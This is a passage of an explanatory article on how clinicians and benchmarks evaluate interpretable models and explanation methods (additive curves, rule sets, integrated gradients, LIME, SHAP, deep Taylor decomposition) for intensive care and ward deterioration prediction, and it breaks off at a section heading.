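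The screen shows the actual contributions that the program adds up, not SHAP estimates, so the explanation is faithful by construction and doctors only need to judge whether it is plausible. This is how researchers caught a pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. A faithful curve can still be hard to judge alone, because when two features carry nearly the same information, one curve can run too high and the other too low, while their sum may be reasonable.

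### Eighty-five curves in four hours

The Münster team used data from 15,589 stays on four intensive care units between 2006 and 2019. In 891 of them (5.7%), the patient returned to intensive or intermediate care, or died, within three days of moving to an ordinary ward. Clinicians in the department preferred a three-day limit because it would cover conditions they could act on before discharge.

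The team made 1,423 features from 169 variables. Examples include the median, the minimum and the trend of a measurement over the last hours or days of the stay. Nobody could review that many curves in a reasonable time, so the software selected the 80 most useful features and then added five pairs of features.

One of the two physicians worked on the units and the other was responsible for the department's data systems. Before looking at the curves, they and the developer agreed on four kinds of problem. The inspection took four hours, or about three minutes per curve.

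| Problem | Curves that had it | Removed for this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could interpret the curve | 17 | 10 |
| It contradicted medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| It reflected an artefact in the data | 8 | 6 |
| It encoded a disparity in health care | 0 | 0 |
| At least one problem | 33 | 18 |

Some curves had more than one problem, so the rows add up to more than the totals. The other 52 curves had none.

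The team found thirteen curves that contradicted medical knowledge but removed only six for that reason. It deleted a curve only if the problem was clear and affected a range of values that many patients had, so a curve that went wrong only at rare, extreme values could stay. That rule is defensible for a model meant for everyday use, but the final model still had parts its inspectors considered medically wrong.

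The reviewers found no disparities, but this is only limited evidence that the model has none. The software had not selected patients' sex or the place they were admitted from as features, so there were no curves for either. A disparity could still have entered through other features, and three people looking at one curve at a time would have trouble spotting it.

The five pairs were the five most important parts of the model, and the team removed them all. One combined age with the variation in base excess, a measure of acidity in the blood. Another combined the number of drugs for constipation with the white blood cell count. The physicians could read the values but could not work out what they meant clinically. The 18 deleted parts made up about a fifth of the model's parts and 29% of their total importance.

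### A clotting test that had changed

The most convincing result of the inspection concerned partial thromboplastin time, which measures how many seconds blood takes to clot. Five of the 80 single-feature curves used its highest or lowest value over one to seven days. The team noticed from the histograms of patients' values next to these curves that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019. The model had learned the curves mostly from the old measurements, so they were no longer valid for new patients, and the team deleted all five.

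A feature ranking would probably not have exposed this. The five curves together made up 6.1% of the model's total importance, while the most important single-feature curve, for days since the patient last had a breathing tube, made up 1.7%. A doctor who saw clotting time high on a list would have had no reason to object, since slow clotting can point to a risk of bleeding or a failing liver.

Knowledge of physiology would not have been enough to find the fault either. Finding it required someone who could recognise a change in the hospital's own measurements, and nobody had raised the issue before the inspection. Of the four kinds of problem, artefacts like this one are the easiest to confirm, because the only question is whether the laboratory changed its procedure.

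### Accuracy before and after the inspection

The team measured accuracy mainly by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of flagged patients who are readmitted or die over all possible thresholds for flagging. Random guessing would score about 0.06, the share of all stays with a readmission or death. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over five splits of the data by time.

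| Version of the model | Precision-recall area | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,423 single-feature curves | 0.151 ± 0.028 | 0.652 ± 0.034 |
| 80 selected curves | 0.130 ± 0.021 | 0.681 ± 0.026 |
| 80 curves and five pairs, as inspected | 0.113 ± 0.018 | 0.646 ± 0.010 |
| 67 curves left after inspection | 0.119 ± 0.020 | 0.680 ± 0.025 |

Whether the inspection helped depends on which earlier version the final model is compared with. Its precision-recall area and AUROC were both higher than those of the model the physicians inspected, and the team took this as a sign that it would generalise better. But the version with 80 curves and no pairs had already scored 0.130 and 0.681. The gain seems to come from dropping the pairs, which had made the model worse when the team added them. Deleting the other 13 curves left the AUROC unchanged and slightly lowered the precision-recall area. The ranges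 overlap in every comparison, so the safest reading is that the physicians could delete a fifth of the model without a measurable loss.

The final model also did about as well as gradient boosting, which combines many trees into a model too complex to read and scored 0.123 and 0.665 with all 1,423 features. Neither model predicted readmission very well. At a threshold that catches half of the returning patients, about 11% of the flagged patients would return, or eight false alarms for every correct one, so a doctor could approve of all 67 remaining curves and still find the predictions of little use.

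The team then retrained the model on Boston records from MIMIC-IV, using 66 of the 67 features, and tested it there, with an AUROC of 0.760. The higher score supports the choice of features and the method. It does not show that the curves the physicians approved in Münster hold in Boston, because retraining produced new curves.

### What the physicians found difficult

The difficulties the team recorded during the inspection are at least as informative as the counts. The hardest part was deciding how severe a problem had to be to count, because most curves had at least a slight degree of one of the problems and many could have been judged either way. The team expected other physicians to choose differently. It could not measure this because the three inspectors discussed each curve and decided together, so there were no separate ratings to compare.

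The physicians were also not used to looking at one curve at a time. At the bedside they combine many measurements and consider the patient's whole history, whereas each curve covers a single number from a fixed period before discharge. They found trends and measures of spread harder to judge than plain values.

Two of the recorded tendencies make the physicians' approval less reliable. The physicians tended to explain curves without clear evidence, and an explanation devised after seeing a curve is weak support for it. They also tended to trust the model more when a curve was harder to read, because they assumed the algorithm had found something useful. This works against the purpose of an inspection, since a curve that puzzles a doctor deserves more suspicion. The team removed ten curves because nobody could interpret them, but did not remove seven others with the same problem on those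 grounds.

### Asking clinicians before they see the result

One way to avoid invented explanations is to collect clinicians' opinions first. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) used software to analyse 24,508 cases from MIMIC-II, an older version of the Boston database, and derive 126 rules that predict death in hospital. Each rule describes a group of patients, for example those over 75 with a systolic blood pressure below 80 and a coma score below 10. Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco used a five-point scale to rate each group's risk relative to that of all patients, without seeing how many in the group had died. This took them 41 minutes on average.

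The researchers ranked the rules once by the clinicians' ratings and once by the actual death rates. Patients in groups that the clinicians considered riskier generally did die more often. The researchers then examined the rules whose two ranks differed most and found several causes for the differences.

The first was an error in the data. Patients with very low coma scores died less often than the clinicians expected. Staff cannot properly assess the responsiveness of a patient with a breathing tube, and the database had given all such patients the lowest score. Of the patients with a tube, 19% died, compared with 28% of those without a tube who scored below 8.

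Breathing tubes also explained why patients with a high oxygenation ratio died more often than clinicians expected. The clinicians had rated a high ratio as a good sign. More than half of all patients had no measured ratio and had been assigned the average, 332.6, the same filled-in value that distorted the curves of Chang and colleagues. Nearly all of these patients had no tube. A rule that begins just above 332.6 excludes them, and most of the patients who remain have a tube. Among patients with a ratio above 336.67, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without one. The clinicians were right that a high ratio is a good sign for the lungs, but in this model it also identified patients who were on a ventilator.

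The oxygenation ratio was the most important feature for predicting both deaths and the clinicians' ratings. A comparison of the two rankings would have shown the same feature at the top, even though the model and the clinicians used it for different reasons. The disagreement over single rules revealed this difference.

In other cases the clinicians seem to have been wrong. They overestimated the risk of patients around 80 whose other measurements were good, and underestimated the risk that goes with high urea or bilirubin. Here a model's disagreement with doctors may reveal something new, or at least correct a mistake. The result for old age needs some caution, because intensive care units may admit only the fitter patients of that age. If so, the clinicians could have overestimated the risk for patients in the database while judging it correctly for seriously ill old people in general.

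Gennatas and colleagues also tested the effect of dropping the rules that clinicians dispute from a model. Accuracy fell on held-out patients from the same records, but rose on a corrected version of the records and on new patients from 2008 to 2012. The disputed rules had apparently captured quirks of the old data that did not last. But when the researchers kept only the 53 rules with the closest agreement, accuracy on the newer data fell again, so some of the rules that clinicians doubted were useful. A large disagreement is a good reason to check the records, but it does not show whether the model or the clinicians are right.

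### Five rules from Leiden

Researchers in the Netherlands have tried to make a readmission model short enough to read in a minute. Lincen Yang, a computer scientist at Leiden University, says intensive care doctors usually get either a model without explanations or one whose explanations they consider incorrect (Leiden University, *Doctors need an AI model they can understand*, 2026). An earlier Dutch thesis, *Predicting Intensive Care Unit Readmission*, found that advanced models predicted readmission no better than logistic regression did, but that XGBoost's explanations were closer to a physician's reasoning than those of logistic regression or neural networks.

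*Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups* (Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues, 2025) used 12,172 admissions to Leiden University Medical Center between 2011 and 2020. Of these patients, 6.71% returned to intensive or medium care within seven days. The software produced five rules from 550 features.

| Patients who meet the rule | Share who returned | Patients |
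|---|---|---|
| Highest urea at least 12.1, and median respiratory rate at least 23.5 in the last 24 hours | 22.3% | 494 |
| Longest clotting time at least 43.1 seconds, and average urea at least 16.3 | 19.9% | 548 |
| Average white cell count at least 20.81 in the last 24 hours | 16.2% | 464 |
| At least six potassium tests in the first 24 hours, and not admitted after heart or chest surgery | 13.1% | 1,979 |
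| At least two platelet tests in the first 24 hours, last urea below 9.2, and admitted after heart or chest surgery | 1.9% | 3,922 |
| None of these | 5.9% | 3,220 |

Most rule-based models put their rules in order, which makes them harder to read than they look. In *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, Yang and van Leeuwen (2024) give an example in which one rule predicts a 72% chance of delay for winter flights in snow, and the next predicts 35% for evening flights from large airports. If the software stops at the first rule that fits, the second rule excludes evening flights from large airports in winter snow, but a reader who sees only that rule would not know this.

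The Leiden model has no such order. When a patient meets two rules, the software pools everyone who meets either one:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{patients in } S_1 \cup S_2 \text{ who returned}}{\text{all patients in } S_1 \cup S_2}$$

The first two rules in the table cover about 110 and 109 returning patients. If 200 patients met both rules and 50 of them returned, the pooled group would have 842 patients, of whom 169 returned, and the predicted risk would be 20%. This is close to the risk for either rule alone, so either rule is an approximately faithful explanation of the prediction. The training method favours overlapping rules with similar risks to keep these values close. But 25% of the patients who met both rules would have returned. A doctor would expect two bad signs to be worse than one, and pooling the groups loses that information.

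The rules were somewhat less accurate than XGBoost, the strongest unreadable model, with an AUROC of 0.705 compared with 0.752, though the confidence intervals overlap.

### High white cells and the expert who disliked the rule

The published rule for the white-cell group uses the average count over the last day before discharge, so a patient with a steady count of 24 meets it and a patient whose count climbs from 6 to 16 does not. Patients who met the rule returned 2.4 times as often as average. Leiden Bio Science Park's *LUMC develops explainable AI to help decide when ICU patients are ready* and ICT&health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge* (2026) both singled out this group, but they describe patients whose white cell count rises sharply in the last 24 hours before discharge and who return more than three times as often as average. Only the group with high urea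 and fast breathing exceeded three times.

Doctors already know a high white cell count as a sign of infection or inflammation, and Yang and colleagues annotate the rule that way. The size of the risk in patients whom doctors had judged ready to leave may be new. Siri van der Meijden, a technical physician on the team, told ICT&health that a warning could help doctors find and treat an emerging infection before the patient deteriorates on the ward. The Münster model is a closer comparison for a rise in white cells, because it had a curve for the three-day trend in the count. The physicians there removed that curve.

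Another hospital could easily test a rule this simple by checking how many of its patients with an average count above 20.81 return. The Leiden team tested its rules on a random fifth of its own patients, which cannot show whether the rules hold elsewhere.

The 2025 paper gives a clinical annotation for each rule, based on the authors' own knowledge of intensive care patients. The authors already knew the results when they wrote the annotations, which is the same weakness the Münster team noticed in itself. Frequent potassium tests are associated with high risk, and the annotation says that frequent blood tests may reflect an unstable patient. Frequent platelet tests are associated with low risk, and the annotation says that they may reflect routine monitoring of a stable patient. Both may be true, since patients often follow a fixed schedule of tests after heart surgery. But if frequent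 testing can be used to explain either high or low risk, having an explanation is little evidence for the rule.

A more independent judgement comes from *Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning* (Yang, 2024), a doctoral thesis that contains the same five rules. Yang showed them to one expert from the hospital. The expert disliked the white-cell rule, which has only one condition, and the rule with the platelet tests, because of the number of tests. For each, Yang had the software search for a replacement without the offending feature.

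The rule that replaced the platelet rule was almost identical. It required at least two white cell counts in the first 24 hours instead of two platelet tests, kept the other conditions, and covered 3,958 patients with the same 1.9% risk. Although the platelet feature was removed after the expert objected, the new rule still depended on how often staff tested the patient's blood.

The rule that replaced the white-cell rule covered 839 patients who had no measurement of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, in the last 24 hours. Only 3.0% of them returned, so a rule that identified low-risk patients had replaced one that identified high-risk patients. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.705 to 0.704. Yang presents this as a success because the model can incorporate feedback without losing accuracy. But it also means that nobody could tell from the accuracy whether the expert had removed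 a mistake or a useful warning.

The 2025 paper kept both rules that the expert disliked. Yang and colleagues state that they did not run a user study and that one is needed before doctors use the model to make decisions. As of August 2026, the hospital had not started using the model.

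## Clinicians judge the explanations of individual risk alerts

The physicians in Münster spent four hours inspecting one model, but a doctor who gets an alert about a patient has far less time and mainly wants to know what has changed since the last visit. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) compared seven ways of picking out the test results behind an alert. An intensive care doctor and two medical students then judged whether the chosen results showed that the patient was getting worse.

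### Explaining a rise in risk

The team used more than 50,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-III and assumed that a doctor finishes rounds 12 hours after admission. From then until hour 24, they recalculated the patient's risk of dying in hospital every two hours. An alert fired if the risk had risen by at least half since rounds, to at least 20%. A rise from 14% to 21% would set off an alert, but a rise from 40% to 55% would not. The rule excludes patients whose risk is high but steady, because repeated alerts about them would lead staff to ignore the alarm.

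Each method had to name three new results from three different tests, chosen from a list of about 40 tests and vital signs that the team considered easy to interpret. The team left out drugs because a drug such as norepinephrine is associated with a high risk of death even though it lowers that risk. It also left out variation in red blood cell size, which models often use but doctors do not understand well. The explanations were therefore plausible partly because of how the team had chosen the list.

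The new method in the comparison, temporal integrated gradients, builds on an established way of explaining neural networks. A gradient is the change in a prediction for a tiny change in one input. The paper's example is a patient with a temperature of 102°F (38.9°C). A slightly higher or lower reading may barely affect the predicted risk, because the patient clearly has a fever either way. But if the reading was 98°F when the doctor last came round, it has since crossed the fever threshold of 100.4°F, where the prediction may be sensitive. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient over the whole path from the old values to the new ones and multiplies it by the change:

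$$a_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\,b+\alpha(x-b)}\,d\alpha$$

Here p is the predicted risk, x is the set of current inputs and b is the set of starting values, called the baseline. Suppose the risk a model predicts stays at 10% up to 100°F, climbs evenly to 30% at 101°F and stays there. The gradient at 102°F is zero, so a plain gradient would give the fever no weight. But the gradient averages 5 percentage points per degree between 98°F and 102°F, and multiplying that by the 4 degrees gives 20 points, the full rise in risk.

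Users of integrated gradients often set the baseline to zero for every input, but Hardt and colleagues used each patient's last values before the period in question. If the readings are 99°F at noon, 100.1 at 1 pm, 100.2 at 2 pm and 100.9 at 3 pm, the baseline for a rise in risk after 1:30 is 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1. The 3 pm reading differs most from its baseline, so it will probably get most of the credit. Because the baseline contains the same tests at the same times as the real record, the method can never attribute an alert to the ordering of a test, even if the order raised the model's estimate.

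Three of the other methods use no model and count past patients instead. An odds ratio compares how often a range of values occurs in patients who died and in those who survived. Suppose that 200 low readings of urine output come from patients who died and 800 from survivors, while the remaining readings split 600 to 8,400. The odds of death are 0.25 for low readings and 0.071 for the rest, so a low reading has an odds ratio of 3.5. The Rothman index is similar, but divides the death rate for a range by the death rate at the test's average value. In the "time-diffed" versions, the team subtracted the highest earlier score for the same test, so that a heart rate that had been high all day would not count as new.

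### Forty alerts and 800 test results

The three raters covered 40 alerts, all for patients with at least 40 new entries in their record since rounds. They could read the chart up to the time of rounds. They then scored more than 800 new results from 1 to 5 for how likely each was to mean that the patient had got worse. The results came in random order so that their position would not affect their scores. The instructions gave a rise in lactate from 1.4 to 3 as an example of a 5. A respiratory rate of 32 scored only a 4, because staff are known to record the rate inconsistently. Scores of 4 and 5 counted as correct.

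| Method | Mortality alerts: share of three picks rated correct (95% interval) | Kidney injury: share of first picks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.57 (0.47 to 0.68) | 0.55 |
| Odds ratio, recent results | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.62) | 0.53 |
| Odds ratio, time-diffed | 0.52 (0.39 to 0.63) | 0.40 |
| Rothman index, time-diffed | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.63) | 0.44 |
| Step-by-step change in predicted risk | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.50) | 0.47 |
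| Attention | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.43) | 0.30 |
| Plain gradients | 0.31 (0.23 to 0.39) | 0.52 |
| Random choice | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.33) | 0.10 |

Each method made 120 picks for the mortality alerts, so the raters accepted about 68 from integrated gradients and 62 from each of the counting methods. The intervals overlap so much that this difference could easily be due to chance. Random choice also did fairly well, since a patient ill enough to set off an alert has many worrying results. Attention, the weights some neural networks give to past events when combining them into a prediction, may have been no better than random choice.

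The counting methods do not use a model's predictions, so they cannot explain them, yet the raters liked their picks about as much as those of the best attribution method. Clinicians' approval therefore does not show that an explanation describes a model, since a list of the patient's most alarming recent results will get the same approval. This is unsurprising, because the raters were asked whether a result meant that the patient was worse, and they could not know whether it had affected the prediction.

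The explanations were also only loosely connected to the alerts, because one neural network generated the alerts while separate networks, trained on the listed tests, supplied the gradients and attention weights. The team wanted to judge the explanations independently of the quality of the alerts, and acknowledged that the explanations might not be faithful to the alerts. If the alerting network had relied on something outside the list, none of the methods could have identified it.

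Integrated gradients may still have an advantage that the scores do not measure. In a patient with presumed sepsis, the predicted risk rose from 62% to 86%. That is a rise of less than half, so it would not meet the alert rule as the paper states it. The time-diffed odds ratio picked a temperature of 102.8°F, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%. The rater accepted the first two, although the patient had already had a fever and low urine output. The high oxygen level probably just meant that the patient was on a ventilator, and the paper also attributes the apparent danger of a normal 500 ml breath to ventilation. Integrated gradients picked low urine output, a diastolic pressure of 55 mmHg and a mean pressure of 74 mmHg. A mean of 74 would not worry most doctors, but this patient's had been 95 for hours. The raters accepted all three.

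### A kidney task with a known answer

Hardt and colleagues also set a task in which the correct explanation did not depend on anyone's opinion. They trained networks to detect acute kidney injury, using a simplified version of the KDIGO criteria for creatinine and urine output. The injury was already present in the data, so the team counted an explanation as correct if the top-ranked input was a recent creatinine or urine value.

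Integrated gradients, the best method, ranked creatinine or urine output first in 55 of 100 cases, compared with about 10 for random choice. Only these two measurements define the condition, but in the other 45 cases the network may have relied on a related one, such as urea. The explanation would then have been faithful but still counted as wrong, because it was scored against the definition of the condition rather than against what the network used.

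With 100 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the top three methods, which again include an odds ratio, are effectively tied. Plain gradients did much better here than with the raters. Attention again did poorly.

### LIME and physicians' own choices

Another way to test an explanation is to have physicians choose the important features before they see it. Kumarakulasinghe, Blomberg and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations on Clinical Machine Learning Classification Models*, did this for sepsis predictions from a random forest. They explained the predictions with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which needs no access to a model's inner workings. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's data, gets the model's prediction for each copy and fits a simple linear model to the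 results:

$$\min_g \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big[f(z)-g(z)\big]^2$$

Here f is the original model, g is the linear model, z runs over the altered copies, and the weight π is larger for copies that are closer to the real patient x. The coefficients of g, usually limited to a few features, are the explanation. A straight line can describe a small part of a curved relationship quite well. If a model has a U-shaped temperature curve, LIME can show that a higher temperature raises the risk for a patient at 40°C and lowers it for one at 34°C.

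The results depend on which altered copies the software happens to draw. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* warns that small changes in this sampling can produce substantially different explanations for the same patient. *S-LIME* (2021) presents a more stable version, which its developers tried on a neural network that predicts sepsis from hourly records. They cautioned that a linear model with a few features may not suit such a network, so a stable explanation could still be poor.

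*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that physicians in the sepsis study agreed with the random forest's predictions in 87% of cases. In 69% of cases, LIME's explanation shared at least two features with the physicians' own ranking. After seeing the explanations, 78% of the physicians were satisfied with them, though inconsistencies in LIME limited their trust. Whether 69% is a good result depends on the length of the lists. With ten features to choose from, two random top-three lists share at least two features 18% of the time, and two random top-five lists 90% of the time.

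Tajgardoon, Samayamuthu and colleagues (2019), in *Patient-Specific Explanations for Predictions of Clinical Outcomes*, tested whether physicians would notice a false explanation. Their model predicted death, admission to intensive care for organ failure, or other severe complications in patients with pneumonia. Three physicians reviewed 40 cases that the model had predicted confidently and correctly, each with an explanation listing six features. In ten cases, the team had replaced the six most important features with the six least important, keeping the original weights. The physicians knew that some explanations were fabricated, but not which ones. The table shows how often at least two of the three physicians agreed with a feature.

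| | Real explanations | Fabricated explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a severe outcome | 81% | 27% |
| Patients without one | 76% | 77% |
| All patients | 78% | 52% |

Physicians could tell valid explanations from invalid ones only for the patients who did badly, although the authors took the overall difference as evidence of a general ability. For patients who did well, the physicians accepted fabricated features as readily as real ones, probably because a normal value of almost anything seems a good reason for low risk. There were only five fabricated cases in each group, so the percentages are uncertain. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt physicians' approval of explanations for low-risk predictions, which matters because most intensive care patients survive.

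### Disagreement among the clinicians

Comparisons with "clinical judgement" are harder to interpret when clinicians disagree with each other. Researchers often measure their agreement with kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of cases in which two raters agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Two doctors who each accept 80% of features at random will agree on 68% of them. If two doctors with the same acceptance rate agree on 84%, kappa is 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A variant called Fleiss' kappa covers more than two raters.

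Two of the physicians who reviewed the pneumonia explanations had a kappa of 0.87, but the third reached only 0.49 and 0.33 with the others. Much of the disagreement was about headache, which appeared in all 30 real explanations. With headache excluded, the third reviewer's kappas rose to 0.76 and 0.58, and the physicians' agreement with LIME rose from 78% to 93%. Common severity scores for pneumonia do not include headache, and Tajgardoon and colleagues suspected a pattern specific to the Pittsburgh data. But nearly all their models used headache, so LIME's explanations were probably correct to include it, even though this lowered the physicians' agreement with them. The team could have checked by reading the model's weights, since it was a logistic regression.

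Intensive care doctors also disagree about the more basic question of whether a patient will survive. *The Perceived Likelihood of Outcome of Critical Care Patients* surveyed 21 intensivists at a Canadian hospital network, who all assessed the same five cases. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.15 on whether the patient would survive intensive care and 0.22 on survival to hospital discharge. With this much disagreement about survival, they may well disagree about which measurements matter too.

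Such disagreement limits how well any explanation can score. Suppose two doctors decide separately whether each feature belongs in an explanation, and give the same answer for 70% of them. For the other 30%, the explanation can match only one doctor, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 85%. Hardt and colleagues do not report how often their three raters agreed, so it is hard to say how far above 0.57 a method could have scored. Small panels make the problem worse, because one unusual rater can shift the result. Gambetti and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of explanations in medicine and found that most had fewer than 25 clinicians.

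Agreement was no better in a study with experienced specialists. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that explains predictions through patterns over time, such as creatinine and urea rising together between hours 18 and 30. Four specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, compared its explanations with those from integrated gradients for 50 intensive care patients. A language model had turned both into short texts.

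By majority vote, the specialists preferred the new method's reasoning in terms of clinical concepts for 39 patients and that of integrated gradients for 4, with 7 ties. All four favoured the new method overall, but their agreement on individual patients was close to what chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa was 0.04 for clinical concepts, 0.18 for usefulness and −0.06 for how accurately each text conveyed its method's findings. Some of this disagreement came from differences in how often the specialists called ties, as one called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie on that last question and another never called a tie. When two specialists both chose a side on clinical concepts, they chose the same one 68% of the time, so even the best possible predictor would match their individual choices only 84% of the time on average.

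Much of the new method's appeal seems to have come from the wording of its labels. A language model had given its patterns labels such as "Progressive AKI" (acute kidney injury). When another language model judged the texts in place of the specialists, the new method beat integrated gradients by 33 to 15. Without the labels, it led by only 24 to 23.

### What clinicians prefer and what moves the prediction

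Clinicians may not be looking for faithfulness. Gambetti and colleagues describe a study by Bienefeld and colleagues in which 112 clinicians and developers assessed a tool that predicts loss of blood flow to the brain after a haemorrhage. The developers stressed understanding the model, while the clinicians wanted explanations that made clinical sense.

The same preference may help explain the results of Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*. They showed 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, four kinds of explanation for mortality predictions based on intensive care admission notes. Fifteen participants preferred reasons written by a large language model, and twelve preferred words highlighted by LIME. The language model had received the note and the predicted outcome, but no information about how the prediction model had reached it. Nobody ranked attention first,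 though it was the only explanation that came directly from the prediction model's internal weights. Twenty-one participants complained that its highlights had little to do with the outcome, and several were bothered by words such as "of" and "with". We cannot tell from the clinicians' ratings whether attention is a bad guide to what the model does or whether the model really did respond to irrelevant words.

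Yeo and colleagues measured faithfulness and plausibility separately, without asking clinicians. For faithfulness, they replaced the measurements that an explanation ranked highest with other values from the same patient and measured how much the prediction changed. For plausibility, they checked whether the highly ranked measurements would count as severe under SOFA. They tested integrated gradients and WinIT, an older method that scores measurements by the effect of removing them over a period of time, on five kinds of neural network. Integrated gradients was more faithful on all five, with scores of 0.031 to 0.067 compared with 0.020 to 0.032 for WinIT. But WinIT agreed better with SOFA on four of the five, so a hospital choosing between them by agreement with SOFA would usually have picked the less faithful method.

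The team's own method showed a similar trade-off. During training, a penalty pushed each pattern towards measurements from a single organ system, which makes the patterns easier for doctors to read. When the team removed the penalty in one of the mortality models, the faithfulness score rose from 0.149 to 0.184, but agreement with SOFA fell from an AUROC of 0.756 to 0.734.

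## Explanations compared with the vital sign that triggered the alarm

Clinicians differ in how they rate an explanation, so a fact from the patient's record would be a more reliable standard. One such fact is the vital sign that triggered an alarm, which hospital software logs. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023), by Aida Brankovic and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, used such a log to test explanations of models that predicted alarms up to eight hours ahead. The team checked whether the top-ranked feature in each explanation was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm. The patients were on ordinary adult wards, not in intensive care.

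### Predicting the alarm instead of the illness

The hospital, Princess Alexandra in Brisbane, uses a warning system called Between the Flags, which raises a red flag when a vital sign is far enough outside its normal range. Brankovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment*, chose to predict this flag instead of death or a transfer to intensive care because staff respond to red flags. A patient with dangerously low blood pressure may recover because someone acted, and a model trained on later outcomes could then underestimate the danger. The flag comes before the response, which reduces this problem.

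A red flag followed within eight hours in about 8% of the records. The models used up to eleven features of each vital sign from the previous 24 hours, such as the lowest value, the average, the latest value, the slope between the last two measurements and the number of measurements. They also used age, sex and the length of the stay so far.

For the 2023 comparison, the team trained a logistic regression, a boosted-tree model (XGBoost) and a neural network. They explained the boosted-tree model with SHAP, and the neural network with both SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition.

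### Deep Taylor decomposition

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted signals from the layer below and passes on the result. Deep Taylor decomposition works backwards from the network's output. It divides the output among the neurons of the last hidden layer according to their contributions, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons in the layer below, and so on down to the inputs.

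Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, developed the method for image recognition. The name refers to the Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function by a straight line near a chosen point:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

Here x is the actual input and x̃ is a "root point", a similar input for which the output is zero. Each term of the sum is one input variable's share of the output. Finding a good root point for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible, so the method makes a separate small expansion for every neuron.

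Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness*, applied it to 163,050 Danish hospital admissions. In the hidden layers they used the rule

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}^{+}a_i}{\sum_k w_{kj}^{+}a_k}\,R_j$$

where R_j is the portion that neuron j has received, a_i is the activity of neuron i in the layer below, and w⁺ is the weight between them, with negative weights set to zero. Suppose the output is 2.0 and two hidden neurons receive 1.6 and 0.4. The first got three quarters of its positive input from oxygen saturation and a quarter from respiratory rate, so these receive 1.2 and 0.4. The second got equal input from respiratory rate and blood pressure, so each receives 0.2. The totals are 1.2 for oxygen saturation, 0.6 for respiratory rate and 0.2 for blood pressure, which add up to the output of 2.0.

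This rule never produces negative shares, so the method, unlike SHAP, cannot show that a normal heart rate lowered the risk. Its formal properties also do not guarantee a good explanation. Montavon and colleagues point out that a rule giving the entire output to the first input would still produce shares that are never negative and add up to the output.

### Matches with and without length of stay

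The team scored only the alarms that a model had predicted correctly. If several alarms followed, the team counted only the first. Any feature based on the vital sign that triggered the alarm was a match, so the day's lowest oxygen saturation matched an oxygen saturation alarm.

| Model and explanation | Matches among all correct predictions | Length of stay or another administrative feature came first | Matches after dropping those cases |
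|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, SHAP | 48% | 37% | 76% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% | 79% |
| Neural network, deep Taylor decomposition | 73% | 2.7% | 75% |

The paper gives a range of 75 to 80% for the results after dropping cases. The figures in the last column are the first percentage divided by the share of cases that remained, and they all fall within that range.

Length of stay can never trigger an alarm, so every case the team dropped was a mismatch. Dropping these cases reduced the total but not the number of matches. For every 100 alarms the boosted trees predicted correctly, the explanation matched the trigger in 48. After the exclusion, 63 alarms remained, including the same 48 matches. Deep Taylor decomposition went from the best result to the worst because it had few mismatches of this kind to drop.

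The paper calls the higher figures clinically relevant and the explanations "potentially reliable and actionable". But the figures show only that when a vital sign ranked first, it was usually the one that later triggered the alarm. A doctor using the tree model would still see an administrative feature as the leading reason in more than a third of its correct alerts, and length of stay reflects the course of care more than the patient's physical state. Scoring the highest-ranked vital sign in these cases, instead of excluding them, would have shown whether the rest of the explanation was informative.

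Even 75% is hard to judge without a baseline. If 60% of the alarms were for low oxygen saturation, a method that always ranked oxygen saturation first would match 60% of them. A tougher baseline would always pick the vital sign closest to its alarm limit at the time of the prediction, which a nurse can read off the chart. This rule might do well because the model's inputs include the vital signs that define the alarm.

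However, some alarms may have been impossible to match, because the recorded triggers included a sedation score, which was not among the inputs. The 2022 model's only entry for consciousness was a yes or no for whether staff had assessed it.

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2024) were more sceptical in the journal version of the study, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models*. They reported matches of 0.47 to 0.8 and concluded that the explanations are "not trustworthy to guide clinical interventions". They still thought explanations could offer useful insights and help developers find faults in a model.

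### Why the trigger is not the cause

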